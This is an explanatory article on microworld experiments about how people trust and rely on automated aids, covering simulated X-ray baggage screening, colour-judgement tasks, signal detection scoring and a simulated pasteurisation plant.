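# Microworld experiments on how people use automation

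## What a microworld is and the problem it addresses

A microworld is a simplified, interactive computer simulation of a real task, which researchers use for controlled experiments. In research on automation, the participant usually does the simulated task with help from an automated aid, a system that gives advice or takes over part of the work. In one microworld, people search X-ray images of bags as an airport security officer would; in another, they run a pasteurisation plant. The experimenter can change one thing, such as how often the aid is right, and see what people do differently.

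The practical interest comes from accidents and from useful machines that people refused to use. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, gives an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

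Investigators can usually establish what a ship's crew did, but it is harder to establish why. Trust in the equipment, workload, training and the layout of the displays all affect the crew at the same time, and nobody can rerun the voyage with a better navigation system to see whether the crew would have checked it less. Field researchers do learn things from real systems, but they can rarely separate one cause from the others. Elg (1996), in *An Approach for Understanding Learning and Decision Making in Complex Dynamic Systems*, overstates the problem by calling it impossible to get useful and valid information from most dynamic systems outside the laboratory, but also notes the expense of trying.

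The traditional laboratory has the opposite problem. Kantowitz (2001), in *Using Microworlds to Design Intelligent Interfaces that Minimize Driver Distraction*, describes an early training in eyeblink conditioning. The participant is strapped into a chair, looks at simple shapes and receives puffs of nitrogen on the cornea. Experimenters control everything, and the results look much like those from rabbits. Kantowitz did not find this surprising, because the human participants had little chance to do anything else.

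Brehmer and Dörner (1993), in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, proposed microworlds as a middle way between laboratory experiments and field studies. They argued that a simulation can stay fairly close to reality while the experimenter keeps systematic control of the factors under study. Microworlds in their sense are complex, with a structure of goals to pursue; dynamic, with events that run on in real time; and opaque, so that the person has to infer how the system works. In one such simulation, of firefighting, the fire keeps spreading while the commander thinks, a crew sent to one front is unavailable at another, and the commander has to work out from incomplete information where the fire will go next.

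Brehmer and Dörner described three lines of research with these simulations. In studies of individual differences, researchers give many people the same scenario and look for what distinguishes those who manage it well. Much of the early interest came from this line of research, because intelligence tests had turned out to be poor predictors of performance outside academic settings, as Funke (2001) recounts in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*. Case studies follow single people closely through a scenario. Experiments vary some feature of the system and compare how groups respond.

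Dörner came to doubt experiments for this purpose. He argued that when several influences on behaviour interact, only controlled single-case studies, combined with computer simulations of the person's thinking, can reveal what is going on. Funke replied that Dörner had confused a research method with a statistical one. Analysis of variance, the standard technique for comparing group averages, works badly for some kinds of causal structure, but a researcher can run an experiment and analyse the data another way. Research on automation has mostly used experiments.

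DiFonzo, Hantula and Bordia (1998), in *Microworlds for experimental research*, drew on work with simulated stock trading and internet shopping to claim that a researcher can have control, easy data collection and realism together. Gonzalez, Vanyukov and Martin (2005), in *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making*, were more guarded and wrote of "some unavoidable sacrifice of realism". The two positions are closer than they sound, because a trading simulation is more realistic than the eyeblink chair, with little loss of control, but clearly less realistic than a trading floor. The disagreement is over whether the missing realism matters for the question being studied.

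Funke worried instead about each team building its own microworld with its own hidden structure. When two teams get different results, it is unclear whether the cause is what they manipulated or some peculiarity of the task. Funke's remedy was to generate many tasks from one mathematical framework, so that researchers could at least state how two tasks differ.

### Realism, tractability and engagement

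Ehret, Gray and Kirschenbaum (2000), who built a microworld of submarine warfare, suggested three dimensions for comparing simulations, which Kantowitz illustrates with examples. Realism is how closely experience in the simulated world matches experience in the real one. A simulated process plant, for instance, should obey the same laws of thermodynamics as a physical plant. Tractability is how effectively a researcher can use the simulation to answer a question. Engagement is participants' willingness to suspend disbelief and act as they naturally would.

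A simulation can be low in realism and still be useful for research. Kantowitz and two colleagues had Seattle firefighters direct simulated air traffic to study how experienced teams worked under leaders with a known management style, rather than to study air traffic control itself. Two controllers sat at separate screens showing the same airport, neither able to see the other's screen, and a leader with no screen had to coordinate them. The task was highly tractable for this question because the firefighters learned the commands quickly but could not route the traffic without teamwork.

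Engagement depends on the person as well as the program. Airline pilots will willingly fly a crude trainer because they can fill in the missing details. Military pilots who think side-stick controllers don't belong in an aeroplane might refuse to take part in a study of them, however good the simulation. One truck driver with an accident-free career stormed out of Kantowitz's simulator after a simulated crash.

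The clearest example of how the three dimensions can vary independently is the Battelle Route Guidance Simulator, which ran on two linked personal computers of the early 1990s. One screen showed video of traffic and the other a map. Drivers tried to reach a destination as fast as possible, asking the system about congestion on each stretch of road before choosing it, and the system's reports were not always accurate. A cash bonus, usually $15, stayed on display and shrank as the journey went on. Drivers got angry when they were stuck in the simulated traffic jams. The researchers also built two maps with an identical network of roads and labelled one as Seattle and the other as an invented "New City". This let them separate the effect of knowing a place from the effect of its layout, which no road experiment could do. Drivers accepted unreliable information up to a point, and they demanded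 more reliable information in the familiar city.

These dimensions give a rough scale. Abstract tasks, with simple stimuli and very few things to do, are at one end, and microworlds occupy a broad middle. Full-scope simulators are at the other end. They reproduce a complete workplace, such as the control room of a nuclear power station, and normally need trained operators. Realism tends to increase toward the simulator end and tractability to decrease, because a richer simulation costs more to build and leaves more things uncontrolled. Engagement does not necessarily increase with realism, as the angry drivers show.

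### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

People who study automation need to distinguish what someone thinks of a system from what they do with it. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that automation will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the automation does or indicates. In their account, beliefs about the system influence trust, trust shapes an intention to use the system, and that intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid completely and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or doing so takes more effort than it is worth.

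Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, as on the *Royal Majesty*. Disuse means failing to rely on it when one should, as in the paper mills. Lee and See take both terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They concede that treating reliance as a yes-or-no choice is a simplification, because real automation has many modes and people rely on it to varying degrees.

Terms vary between researchers. For aids that raise alarms, some use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and reserve "reliance" for acting on the assumption that all is well because no alarm has sounded. Others use "dependence" for both.

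### An abstract task: mostly blue or mostly orange?

A series of experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada is near the abstract end of the scale. In each of 300 trials, the participant looks at an image made of blue and orange in a ratio of 51 to 49 and says which colour there is more of. An automated aid also gives an answer. The aid is scripted, so the experimenters decide in advance how often it will be right.

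Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, raised the aid's overall accuracy from 50% to 100% for one group and lowered it from 100% to 50% for another. With two colours to choose from, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Trust rose with accuracy only in a second experiment, in which the aid started at 70%. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust has difficulty recovering from early experience of a poor system.

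Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured directly whether people used an aid's advice, which the earlier work had not done. Participants answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, and dependence was the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer. The aid's accuracy changed by ten percentage points after every 50 trials, improving for one group and worsening for the other. Participants rated their trust and their self-confidence every ten trials. This time trust showed no significant change in either group. Dependence rose slightly with the improving aid and fell slightly with the worsening one, by two or three percentage points per block of trials. The two trends differed clearly from each other, but neither was statistically significant on its own.

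The accuracy of participants' final answers followed the aid's accuracy much more strongly. Holland and colleagues read this as a sign that people depend on a system without gaining or losing trust in it. But a participant who switched at a constant rate, and never noticed that the aid was changing, would still score better when the aid was better. The number of switches is more direct evidence of changing behaviour, and it changed only slightly.

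Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, tested whether the trust ratings were flat because nobody had told participants whether they or the aid had been right. They gave 80 participants the true answer after each trial, but trust still did not follow the aid's accuracy. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout the experiment, even though its accuracy had fallen to chance by the last block.

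Across three versions of nearly the same task, trust fell in both groups in one, stayed flat in both in another, and stayed flat with a lasting gap between the groups in the third. Holland and colleagues suspect that committing to an answer before seeing the advice changes how people judge the advice. That is plausible, and it makes Funke's objection look more serious, because a small change in procedure within one research group may have been enough to change the result.

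The 2024 experiment with two answers also had a cover story, which asked participants to imagine they were geological surveyors telling acidic soil from less acidic soil at six sites. The blue and orange squares represented the soil samples, and the aid's accuracy changed at each new site. Does such a story turn an abstract task into a microworld?

The soil survey hardly counts as a microworld by Brehmer and Dörner's criteria. Nothing changes while the participant thinks, no decision affects the next image, and only the aid is opaque. Funke's criteria are stricter. They distinguish a complex system by connections between its variables and change over time, and the survey has neither. The story may still affect behaviour, since Funke also reports that the labels on a problem strongly influence how people solve it.

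A looser test is whether the simulation keeps the part of a real job that the experiment is about. The soil survey fails this test too, because surveyors do not classify soil by counting coloured squares. A sonar task comes closer. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (2021), 70 adults from the Dalhousie community searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines. The researchers measured the noise in each image, applied it to an ideal picture of a mine and placed the result in the scene. They therefore knew exactly where every mine was, and participants still faced something like the operator's problem of finding a faint object in a cluttered picture. The X-ray task is a microworld in this looser sense. Each bag is a separate picture, so the task does not keep changing as a fire or a factory does, but real screeners also look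 at one bag after another.

### Two kinds of realism, two kinds of validity

Social psychologists distinguish mundane realism, which is how closely a task resembles its real counterpart, from experimental realism, which is how seriously participants take the task and how absorbed they become in it. The Route Guidance Simulator had modest mundane realism but strong experimental realism.

The colour task gives some reason to worry about both. Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and offered four Canadian dollars plus a two-dollar bonus for accuracy above 70%. They then removed everyone whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, reasoning that these people were probably not engaged. That left 80. The 59 people removed are a large number, though some may have been trying hard at a very difficult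 discrimination. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) makes a related point about studies of AI explanations: people with no stake, interest or experience in a task put in less effort, so they don't behave as the real users would.

Realism matters because it affects validity. An experiment has internal validity if the factor the researcher manipulated caused the observed difference. It has external validity if the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks that do not reflect real work among the threats to external validity, along with unrepresentative samples and settings far removed from actual use.

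Lew, Nguyen and colleagues (2011) argue in *Of Course I Wouldn't Do That in Real Life* that poor realism can harm internal as well as external validity, and they give two imaginary experiments. In the first, researchers test a phone game whose monsters change with the player's surroundings, but they test it in a laboratory dressed up as a park and a shop. Players are indifferent to a feature they might have loved in a real park. The comparison between groups is fair, but the result does not generalize to real surroundings. In the second, researchers study whether advertisements distract shoppers by placing slick banners on an amateurish website. The banners stand out far more than they would on a professional site, and only the group shown the banners sees this mismatch. The researchers would therefore wrongly attribute the distraction to advertising itself, when the mismatch caused it.

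More realism does not always solve the problem. Lew and colleagues point out that natural settings add noise and interruptions, and that participants may miss instructions. They also cite Kjeldskov and colleagues, who tested a mobile medical device and found more of the important usability problems in a laboratory decorated as a hospital than in an actual hospital.

Reviewers of driving simulators distinguish absolute validity, where the simulator gives the same values as the road, from relative validity, where it only puts conditions in the same order. Kantowitz prefers to ask how well simulator results predict road results. If drivers go faster in the simulator by a regular amount, their road speeds can still be predicted. In one comparison of the speeds at which drivers entered curves, simulator speeds at first accounted for only 6% of the variation on the road. But the straight stretches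 before the simulated curves differed from those before the real ones. After correcting for speed on the straights, and for how inconsistently the same drivers drove the real road on two occasions, Kantowitz put the figure above 90%. Because the correction was so large and was made after the fact, the comparison should be repeated with matched roads, which Kantowitz agrees would have been the better design.

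### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

In many experiments with automated aids, participants decide whether a target is present, such as a weapon, a mine or a faulty part. Signal detection theory is the standard way to score such decisions. It measures separately how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how readily they say "target".

For example, in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), participants acted as quality inspectors and saw vertical bars that stood for products. The experimenters drew the lengths of intact and faulty products from two normal distributions (bell curves) with different averages. The curves overlap, so some lengths could belong to either kind, and no rule can classify every product correctly. The best an inspector can do is choose a cut-off length, called the criterion, and reject whatever lies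 beyond it.

Suppose two inspectors each examine 200 products, of which 40 are faulty. The prevalence, or share of cases that contain a target (here, a faulty product), is 20%. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Strict inspector | Lenient inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, rejected (hits) | 32 | 36 |
| Faulty, passed (misses) | 8 | 4 |
| Sound, rejected (false alarms) | 16 | 32 |
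| Sound, passed (correct rejections) | 144 | 128 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |

The strict inspector demands more evidence before rejecting a product. The lenient one catches more faults but throws away twice as many sound products. To find out which of them sees the difference better, researchers compute sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

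The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The strict inspector's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the lenient inspector's is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, so they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart. If the two bell curves have the same width, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, and a d′ of zero means the person cannot tell the two kinds apart.

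A common measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is +0.22 for the strict inspector, −0.22 for the lenient one, and zero for a person who favors neither response.

Overall accuracy would not have shown any of this. The strict inspector is right 88% of the time and the lenient one 82%, although they are equally good at telling sound products from defective ones. A third inspector who passed every product without looking would score 80%.

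Results also depend on prevalence, the proportion of cases that contain a target. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) put a target in half of the images, and they note from earlier work that changing this proportion shifts people's criterion but not their ability to detect targets. For an automated aid, prevalence also affects how often an alarm is correct. If an aid has the strict inspector's hit and false-alarm rates, 32 of its 48 alarms are correct at 20% prevalence, a positive predictive value of 67%. If only 20 in every 1,000 products are faulty, the same aid raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 products, and its positive predictive value drops to 14%. An operator who starts ignoring the aid's alarms may therefore still have judged its d′ correctly.

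## How the simulated airport X-ray screening task works

Several research groups have built microworlds around airport X-ray screening. *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) describes one version in unusual detail. Drzakowski, who later published as Stephanie Merritt, wrote it as a master's thesis at Michigan State University to explain why organisations often gain less from automation than they expect.

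Drzakowski traced the problem to two decisions. People may leave a good aid switched off, or they may switch it on and then fail to notice its mistakes. To study both, an experimenter needs an aid that is sometimes wrong and that people can choose whether to use.

Luggage inspection suits this purpose well because most students have watched a bag go through a scanner and need only a page of instructions. They also think the job matters. Airline safety was a major public concern in 2005, and Drzakowski suspected that this concern made some students search more bags than the scoring justified.

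Decisions in the X-ray task are also easy to score, because the experimenter puts the weapons into the bags and knows whether each decision is right. In the firefighting simulation, nobody can say for certain what the best order was at a given moment. Officers at a real checkpoint rarely learn what they missed, because they don't normally open the bags they have cleared. Each decision in the X-ray task takes seconds, so one session produces enough of them to calculate hit and false-alarm rates. The aid gives one verdict per bag, so the experimenter can also control how often it is wrong.

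### A session from start to finish

The US Transportation Security Administration supplied the X-rays, and a helper cut and pasted them into 120 images of suitcases. About 30% of the images contained a gun or a knife. Easy images had two to four objects, with any weapon in plain view. The hardest had five to nine objects, with any weapon turned at an angle or hidden behind something else.

The participants were 253 undergraduates, 19 years old on average, who took part for course credit. They first answered questions about personality and about everyday automation, such as cash machines and automatic landing systems. They then read a training page on what to look for, which buttons to press and how the scoring rewarded both speed and accuracy.

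Each student practises for one minute without any aid, and the computer then reports a false score. It tells half of the students that they got 90% of the bags right and the other half that they got 45%, regardless of how well they did, because Drzakowski wanted some to feel confident and others to doubt themselves. The students then rate their confidence and how much they wish the task had been easier.

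A second training page introduces the Automatic Weapons Detector. Some students read that it is right 85% of the time, never breaks down and always gives the same verdict on the same bag. Others read that it is right 65% of the time, sometimes fails to scan a bag and may change its verdict if it scans a bag twice. The detector's actual accuracy matches the figure they read. Students watch it screen bags on its own for one minute, see after each bag whether it was right, and rate how much they trust it.

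The student then has 20 minutes in the main session to screen as many bags as possible with as few errors as possible. Afterwards the student rates trust again, along with how much they liked the detector and how demanding the work was.

### One bag, from display to decision

A suitcase appears on the screen, next to the time remaining and the points so far. It might hold six objects, including one that is half covered by another and could be a knife. The student can click "search bag" or "clear bag" straight away, or turn on the detector first.

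If the student turns the detector on, a small light shows that it is running. The scan takes five seconds. With the poorer detector, the screen shows the word "scanning" throughout. With the better one, the message changes from "acquiring" to "scanning" to "processing", so the student knows more about what it is doing. Then either a red light flashes beside the word "ALERT!" or the word "SAFE" appears in blue. On about a quarter of bags, the poorer detector produces an error message instead, and the student has to screen the bag without it.

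The detector only advises, so the student still has to click "search" or "clear". The computer shows for a few seconds whether the decision was right, and then the next suitcase appears.

### The design and whether it took hold

Drzakowski combined the two false practice scores and the two detectors with two names for the detector, giving eight groups in a 2 × 2 × 2 design. Some students read about "your automated assistant" and others about the Automatic Weapons Detector. The idea of varying the name came from Reeves and Nass, who had found that people like a computer more when it is called a teammate.

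The friendlier name had no clear effect here. Average liking was 3.04 out of 5 with the friendly name and 2.87 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other two manipulations worked moderately well. Confidence differed between the groups by 0.56 standard deviations, and trust before the main session by 0.59. (The printed table gives the higher trust scores to the low-trust group. The correlations beside it are positive, so Drzakowski probably swapped the labels.)

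The two detectors differed in accuracy, breakdowns, consistency and progress messages, so a difference between the groups cannot show which of these four features mattered to participants.

### Why half the students had no choice

In the first round of data collection, most students left the detector off for most bags, and 18 never turned it on, even though pilot tests had suggested that students would use it. Drzakowski reports that students across the whole sample used it for an average of 57% of bags, but that figure includes 124 later students who had to use it. Without them, the average is about 16%.

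This was a problem for studying monitoring as well as use. A student who consults the detector on 16 bags out of 100 will see only two or three wrong verdicts from the better detector and at most five or six from the poorer one, which is too few to show whether the student is good at catching errors.

Drzakowski therefore made the detector come on automatically with every new bag for the remaining students. In total, 129 students had the optional version and 124 had the compulsory one.

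The change saved the study, but Drzakowski could now test predictions about who uses the detector only on the participants for whom it was optional, and most predictions about who monitors it only on those for whom it was compulsory. Each test therefore had about half the planned number of people. With 129 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.24. With all 253, it would have had the same chance of detecting one of about 0.18.

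The change also separated two decisions that Drzakowski had planned to study together: whether to use the aid, and then how closely to check it. People who ask for advice may well check it differently from people who get it whether they want it or not, and the compulsory half only provides evidence about the second group. The two halves also followed different procedures and took place at different stages of data collection, so comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons between randomly assigned groups. However, Drzakowski found no significant differences between the halves in participants' personality, confidence or initial trust.

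One likely reason so few students wanted the detector is that using it on all 120 bags would have taken ten minutes, half the session, and the scoring penalised delay. The poorer detector was also right only 65% of the time. Someone who cleared every bag without looking would have been right 70% of the time, although they would have missed every weapon.

So leaving the detector off may often have been sensible rather than a case of disuse. Among the students who could choose, those who used it more scored fewer points (a correlation of −0.23), and heavy use was associated with a bigger loss when the detector was the poorer one. Weaker students may have asked for more help, so the correlation does not prove that the detector hurt their scores. But it gives little reason to think that most students were losing points by ignoring the detector.

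Students used the detector more on hard images than on easy ones, and some told Drzakowski that they turned to it when the answer was not obvious. The detector's errors were easiest to catch on easy images, so students tended to want help on the images where they would have had the most trouble noticing when it was wrong.

### Who used the detector and who caught its errors

Drzakowski expected that trust, liking, self-confidence, personality and a wish to save mental effort would affect how people treated the detector. The table shows how these factors correlated with using the detector in the half where it was optional, and with catching its errors in the half where it was compulsory. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

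| | Use of the detector | Catching its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated before the main session | 0.30* | −0.14 |
| Liking, rated afterwards | 0.61* | −0.38* |
| Confidence in one's own screening | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Wish for an easier task | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The best-supported result is that students who trusted the detector more also used it more. The 30 heaviest users had an average initial trust of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.57 for the 30 lightest users. Students rated their trust before the main session, so their later use of the detector cannot have caused it. The result is still a correlation, because Drzakowski tested the prediction using the trust students reported rather than the detector they were randomly assigned. Some other difference between trusting and distrusting students could therefore explain it.

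The evidence on monitoring is harder to interpret. Trust before the session did not significantly predict how many errors a student caught, but students who reported more trust afterwards had caught fewer. They may have checked the detector less because they trusted it. But students learned after each bag whether they had been right, so those who had caught several of the detector's errors had good reason to trust it less by the end. Drzakowski's abstract describes the effects of trust and liking on monitoring as positive, but the coefficients are negative, meaning that students who trusted or liked the detector more disagreed with it less.

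Liking had the strongest relationship with use, and Drzakowski argued that liking led to use rather than the reverse. Drzakowski reasoned that if using the detector made people like it, using the good detector should have raised liking more than using the poor one, but it did not. This is a weak test, because people might come to like even a mediocre device by using it. Another of Drzakowski's results suggests that use did increase liking. Students who had to use the detector on every bag liked it more than those who could leave it off, and Drzakowski attributed this to the extra use.

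The trust and liking questionnaires may also have measured much the same attitude. Scores on the two correlated at 0.74 after the session, and trust no longer significantly predicted use once Drzakowski included both in the same analysis.

Drzakowski was surprised that self-confidence had no effect on students' use of the automation, because Lee and Moray had found in 1994 that operators weigh their trust in automation against confidence in their own ability. Drzakowski could not explain the result. The false practice score might have lost its influence as students saw their real results, but confidence predicted use just as poorly in the first half of the session as in the second.

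The picture of the bag stayed on the screen for the five seconds the detector was working, and students had little to do but look at it, so those who used the detector searched the bag anyway. Ratings of mental workload did not differ between the optional and compulsory halves, so students who wanted to save effort had no reason to turn the detector on. A second task might change this. In Phillips and Madhavan's *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, participants screened luggage with a 70% reliable aid while a visual or auditory task distracted them.

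Drzakowski suspected that 20-minute sessions were too short for personality to show, and suggested at least 30 to 60 minutes. Much of the research linking introversion to better monitoring came from vigilance experiments, which can last for hours and leave people bored. Screening suitcases for a cash prize may have kept everyone alert. The explanation is plausible, but the correlations were so close to zero that there was little sign of a hidden effect.

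Students who thought well of automation in general, such as cash machines, trusted the detector more before the main session (a correlation of 0.23), but not after it. By then they seem to have based their trust on their twenty minutes with the detector rather than on their assumptions about machines in general. But the attitude questionnaire was not very consistent, which makes a weak relationship easy to miss.

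### Induced emotions and a second adviser

If people who like the detector tend to use it more, their emotional state might matter too. Shirase (2026) tested this with an X-ray screening aid in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a dissertation that Merritt supervised. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear, and measured whether participants trusted the aid, whether they relied on it and how they reacted to its errors.

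The experiment induced some of the intended emotions, but they were not significantly related to trust or reliance. People's general tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid, consistent with Drzakowski's finding two decades earlier. The emotion result does not contradict the thesis, because being in a cheerful mood is different from liking a particular weapon detector, and people may keep the two separate.

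Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave participants two advisers at once. One was an automated aid, and participants believed the other was a person. Researchers can use this version of the task to see which adviser people follow when the two disagree.

Participants made little use of advice from either the automation or the supposed human. The low use in the thesis may therefore reflect people's preference for trusting their own eyes when searching a picture for a knife, rather than a dislike of machines. Among those who did take advice, participants who liked the automation better than the person shifted towards the automation during the first half of the task. In the later part, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed.

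### Marking a place or giving a verdict

The detector in Drzakowski's 2005 thesis issued alerts for the bag as a whole, without indicating where the weapon might be, so a student who saw an alert but could not find a knife had to decide whether to believe it. Other researchers have used aids that mark a location. Goh (2005) compared direct and indirect cues in a luggage task in *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*.

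*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability on Simulated Luggage* (Liechty, 2019) compared how people screened bags without help, with an aid that marked part of the image, and with an aid that recommended whether to "stop" or "pass" the bag. Participants saw each image for between a quarter of a second and three seconds, then had to make that choice. Sixty people took part across two experiments.

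Researchers vary the viewing time because an aid might help people reach their best performance sooner or might improve that best performance. At a single viewing time, these two effects can look the same. As viewing time increases, accuracy typically starts near chance, rises and then levels off, so testing several viewing times lets researchers estimate separately how fast accuracy rises and how high it gets.

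When the aids were right 90% of the time, both improved people's sensitivity, and marking a location helped more than giving a verdict. Liechty cites a 2006 experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which location cues also worked better. With the cue, people's performance levelled off higher than it did unaided, but they did not reach that level any faster. Liechty's explanation is that people can check a marked area for a knife themselves, whereas a bare "stop" leaves them to search the whole bag. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, the benefits disappeared.

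In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, half of the participants could choose between no support, a signal that the bag might contain a target, and a red frame around the suspicious object. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, which deals with subway security, compares a verdict of "danger" or "safe" with a verdict on a four-level scale and with a system that makes the decision automatically.

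### When the advice arrives

Versions of the task also differ in whether people see the advice before, during or after they look at the bag. Madhavan (2014), in *Is Ignorance Bliss*, showed 40 students 400 images for four seconds each. A text message then gave the aid's verdict before the student answered. The image was gone by then, so students could not look again at a bag the aid had flagged.

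To study how much people should know about a new system, Madhavan had one group read how the aid worked and that it was newly developed and unproven. The other group learned only that they would have an automated aid. The informed group trusted the aid more, despite the warning. When the aid was right 70% of the time, the informed group also agreed with its "no knife" verdicts more often (74% against 63%). This difference disappeared when the aid was right 90% of the time. Madhavan also calls a difference in agreement with the aid's alarms significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the paper's threshold of 0.05.

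In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016), 24 participants did the task in a brain scanner, half with advice supposedly from a human expert and half with advice supposedly from an expert machine. A recommendation to search or clear the bag appeared first, for two seconds, and then the bag appeared for four seconds. The participant then had up to four seconds to accept or reject the recommendation. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind brain activity, so the researchers added pauses of varying length, which brought the time per bag to about 20 seconds. Participants saw 64 bags in all.

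| | Drzakowski | Madhavan | Goodyear and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 120 | 400 | 64 |
| Share with a weapon | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Time to look at a bag | No fixed limit | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Advice arrives | While the bag is on screen | After the bag has gone | Before the bag appears |
| Participant can avoid the advice | Yes, in the optional half | No | No |

These differences make it risky to compare levels of reliance across versions. People who have already seen the bag can compare the advice with their own opinion, while people who see "search" first may look at the bag differently. Only the optional half of Drzakowski's study recorded whether people wanted advice. The other versions recorded whether people agreed with it, and people often agree with an aid because they would have given the same answer anyway.

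The advice that Goodyear and colleagues used was also very poor. It was right 60% of the time and never missed a knife, but it recommended searching nine bags out of ten. Since half of the bags contained a knife, a recommendation to search raised the chance of finding one only from 50% to 56%. In a separate behavioural study, ten people who did the task without advice performed better than both groups in the scanner. The bad advice is the most likely reason, although working inside a scanner may have contributed.

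People gave up on the human adviser faster than on the machine, the opposite of what Goodyear and colleagues had expected. Participants began by rating the human as more reliable than the machine, and their trust in the human fell over the session. Acceptance of bad advice also changed differently over the session in the two groups, and in the second half the people with the human adviser accepted less of it. The paper gives a p-value of 0.040 for that last comparison, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.08 on the two-tailed test the researchers said they used. With 12 people in each group, this difference is weak evidence at best.

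The scans showed more activity in several brain regions when people received bad advice from the human in the first half of the session. These regions included the precuneus, which other studies link to judging people's characters, and the posterior insula, which they link to sensing the state of one's own body. Goodyear and colleagues infer that participants were reassessing the human adviser as a person. That would fit the falling trust ratings, but both regions are active in many other kinds of thinking, so the scans alone cannot confirm this.

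## Microworlds in which people run a continuous process

In many jobs with automation, the operator runs a process that keeps changing. Milk keeps flowing through a dairy whether or not the operator acts, a change to the heating takes time to show, and a bad setting now may cause trouble minutes later. In baggage screening, by contrast, a suitcase stays the same while the screener looks at it, and a wrong decision about one bag doesn't affect the next. The operator of a continuous process can also hand part of the work to an automatic controller and take it back. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, and researchers study it with microworlds that run continuously. The best known simulates a pasteurisation plant, and a more recent one, Rancor, simulates a simplified nuclear plant.

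### Inside the pasteurisation plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which people ran a simulated dairy. Jieun Lee reprogrammed the simulated plant to repeat their work, and *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes how the plant operates.

Raw milk runs into a main vat. A pump sends it through a heater, and a three-way valve directs it according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat and counts as production. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator always sets the flow and temperature of the heating steam by hand. The pump has a manual mode, in which the operator types in a target flow rate, and an automatic mode, in which it adjusts itself to match the milk coming in.

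The settings depend on each other. If the operator speeds up the pump, milk spends less time in the heater and comes out cooler, so the operator has to adjust the steam too. If the pump runs faster than the inflow, it also drains the vat, and an empty vat shuts down the plant. Participants try to pasteurise as much milk as they can while keeping about 500 litres in the vat.

Faults can affect what the pump does or what its display shows. The pump may deliver the flow the operator asked for, always 10% more, or an amount that varies at random around the request. The display may be accurate, read 10% too high, or vary at random. Combining these gives nine versions of the plant, and every participant runs each version four times. An operator who asks for 20 litres per second and sees 22 cannot tell from the reading alone whether the pump or the display is wrong.

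Learning to run the plant takes practice. The twelve students in Jieun Lee's experiment needed between 8 and 17 training sessions, and they could start the experiment only after keeping their scores above 80% for four runs. Three still crashed the plant during the experiment, and Lee removed their data.

### How faults affected trust in the pump

Muir and Moray found that operators' trust in the pump depended mainly on how competent it seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less, and did the work by hand when they distrusted the automation.

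Trust also depended on the kind of error. In Jieun Lee's account of Muir and Moray's data, trust tended to grow with experience when the pump worked perfectly or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. This makes sense, because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much by asking for less.

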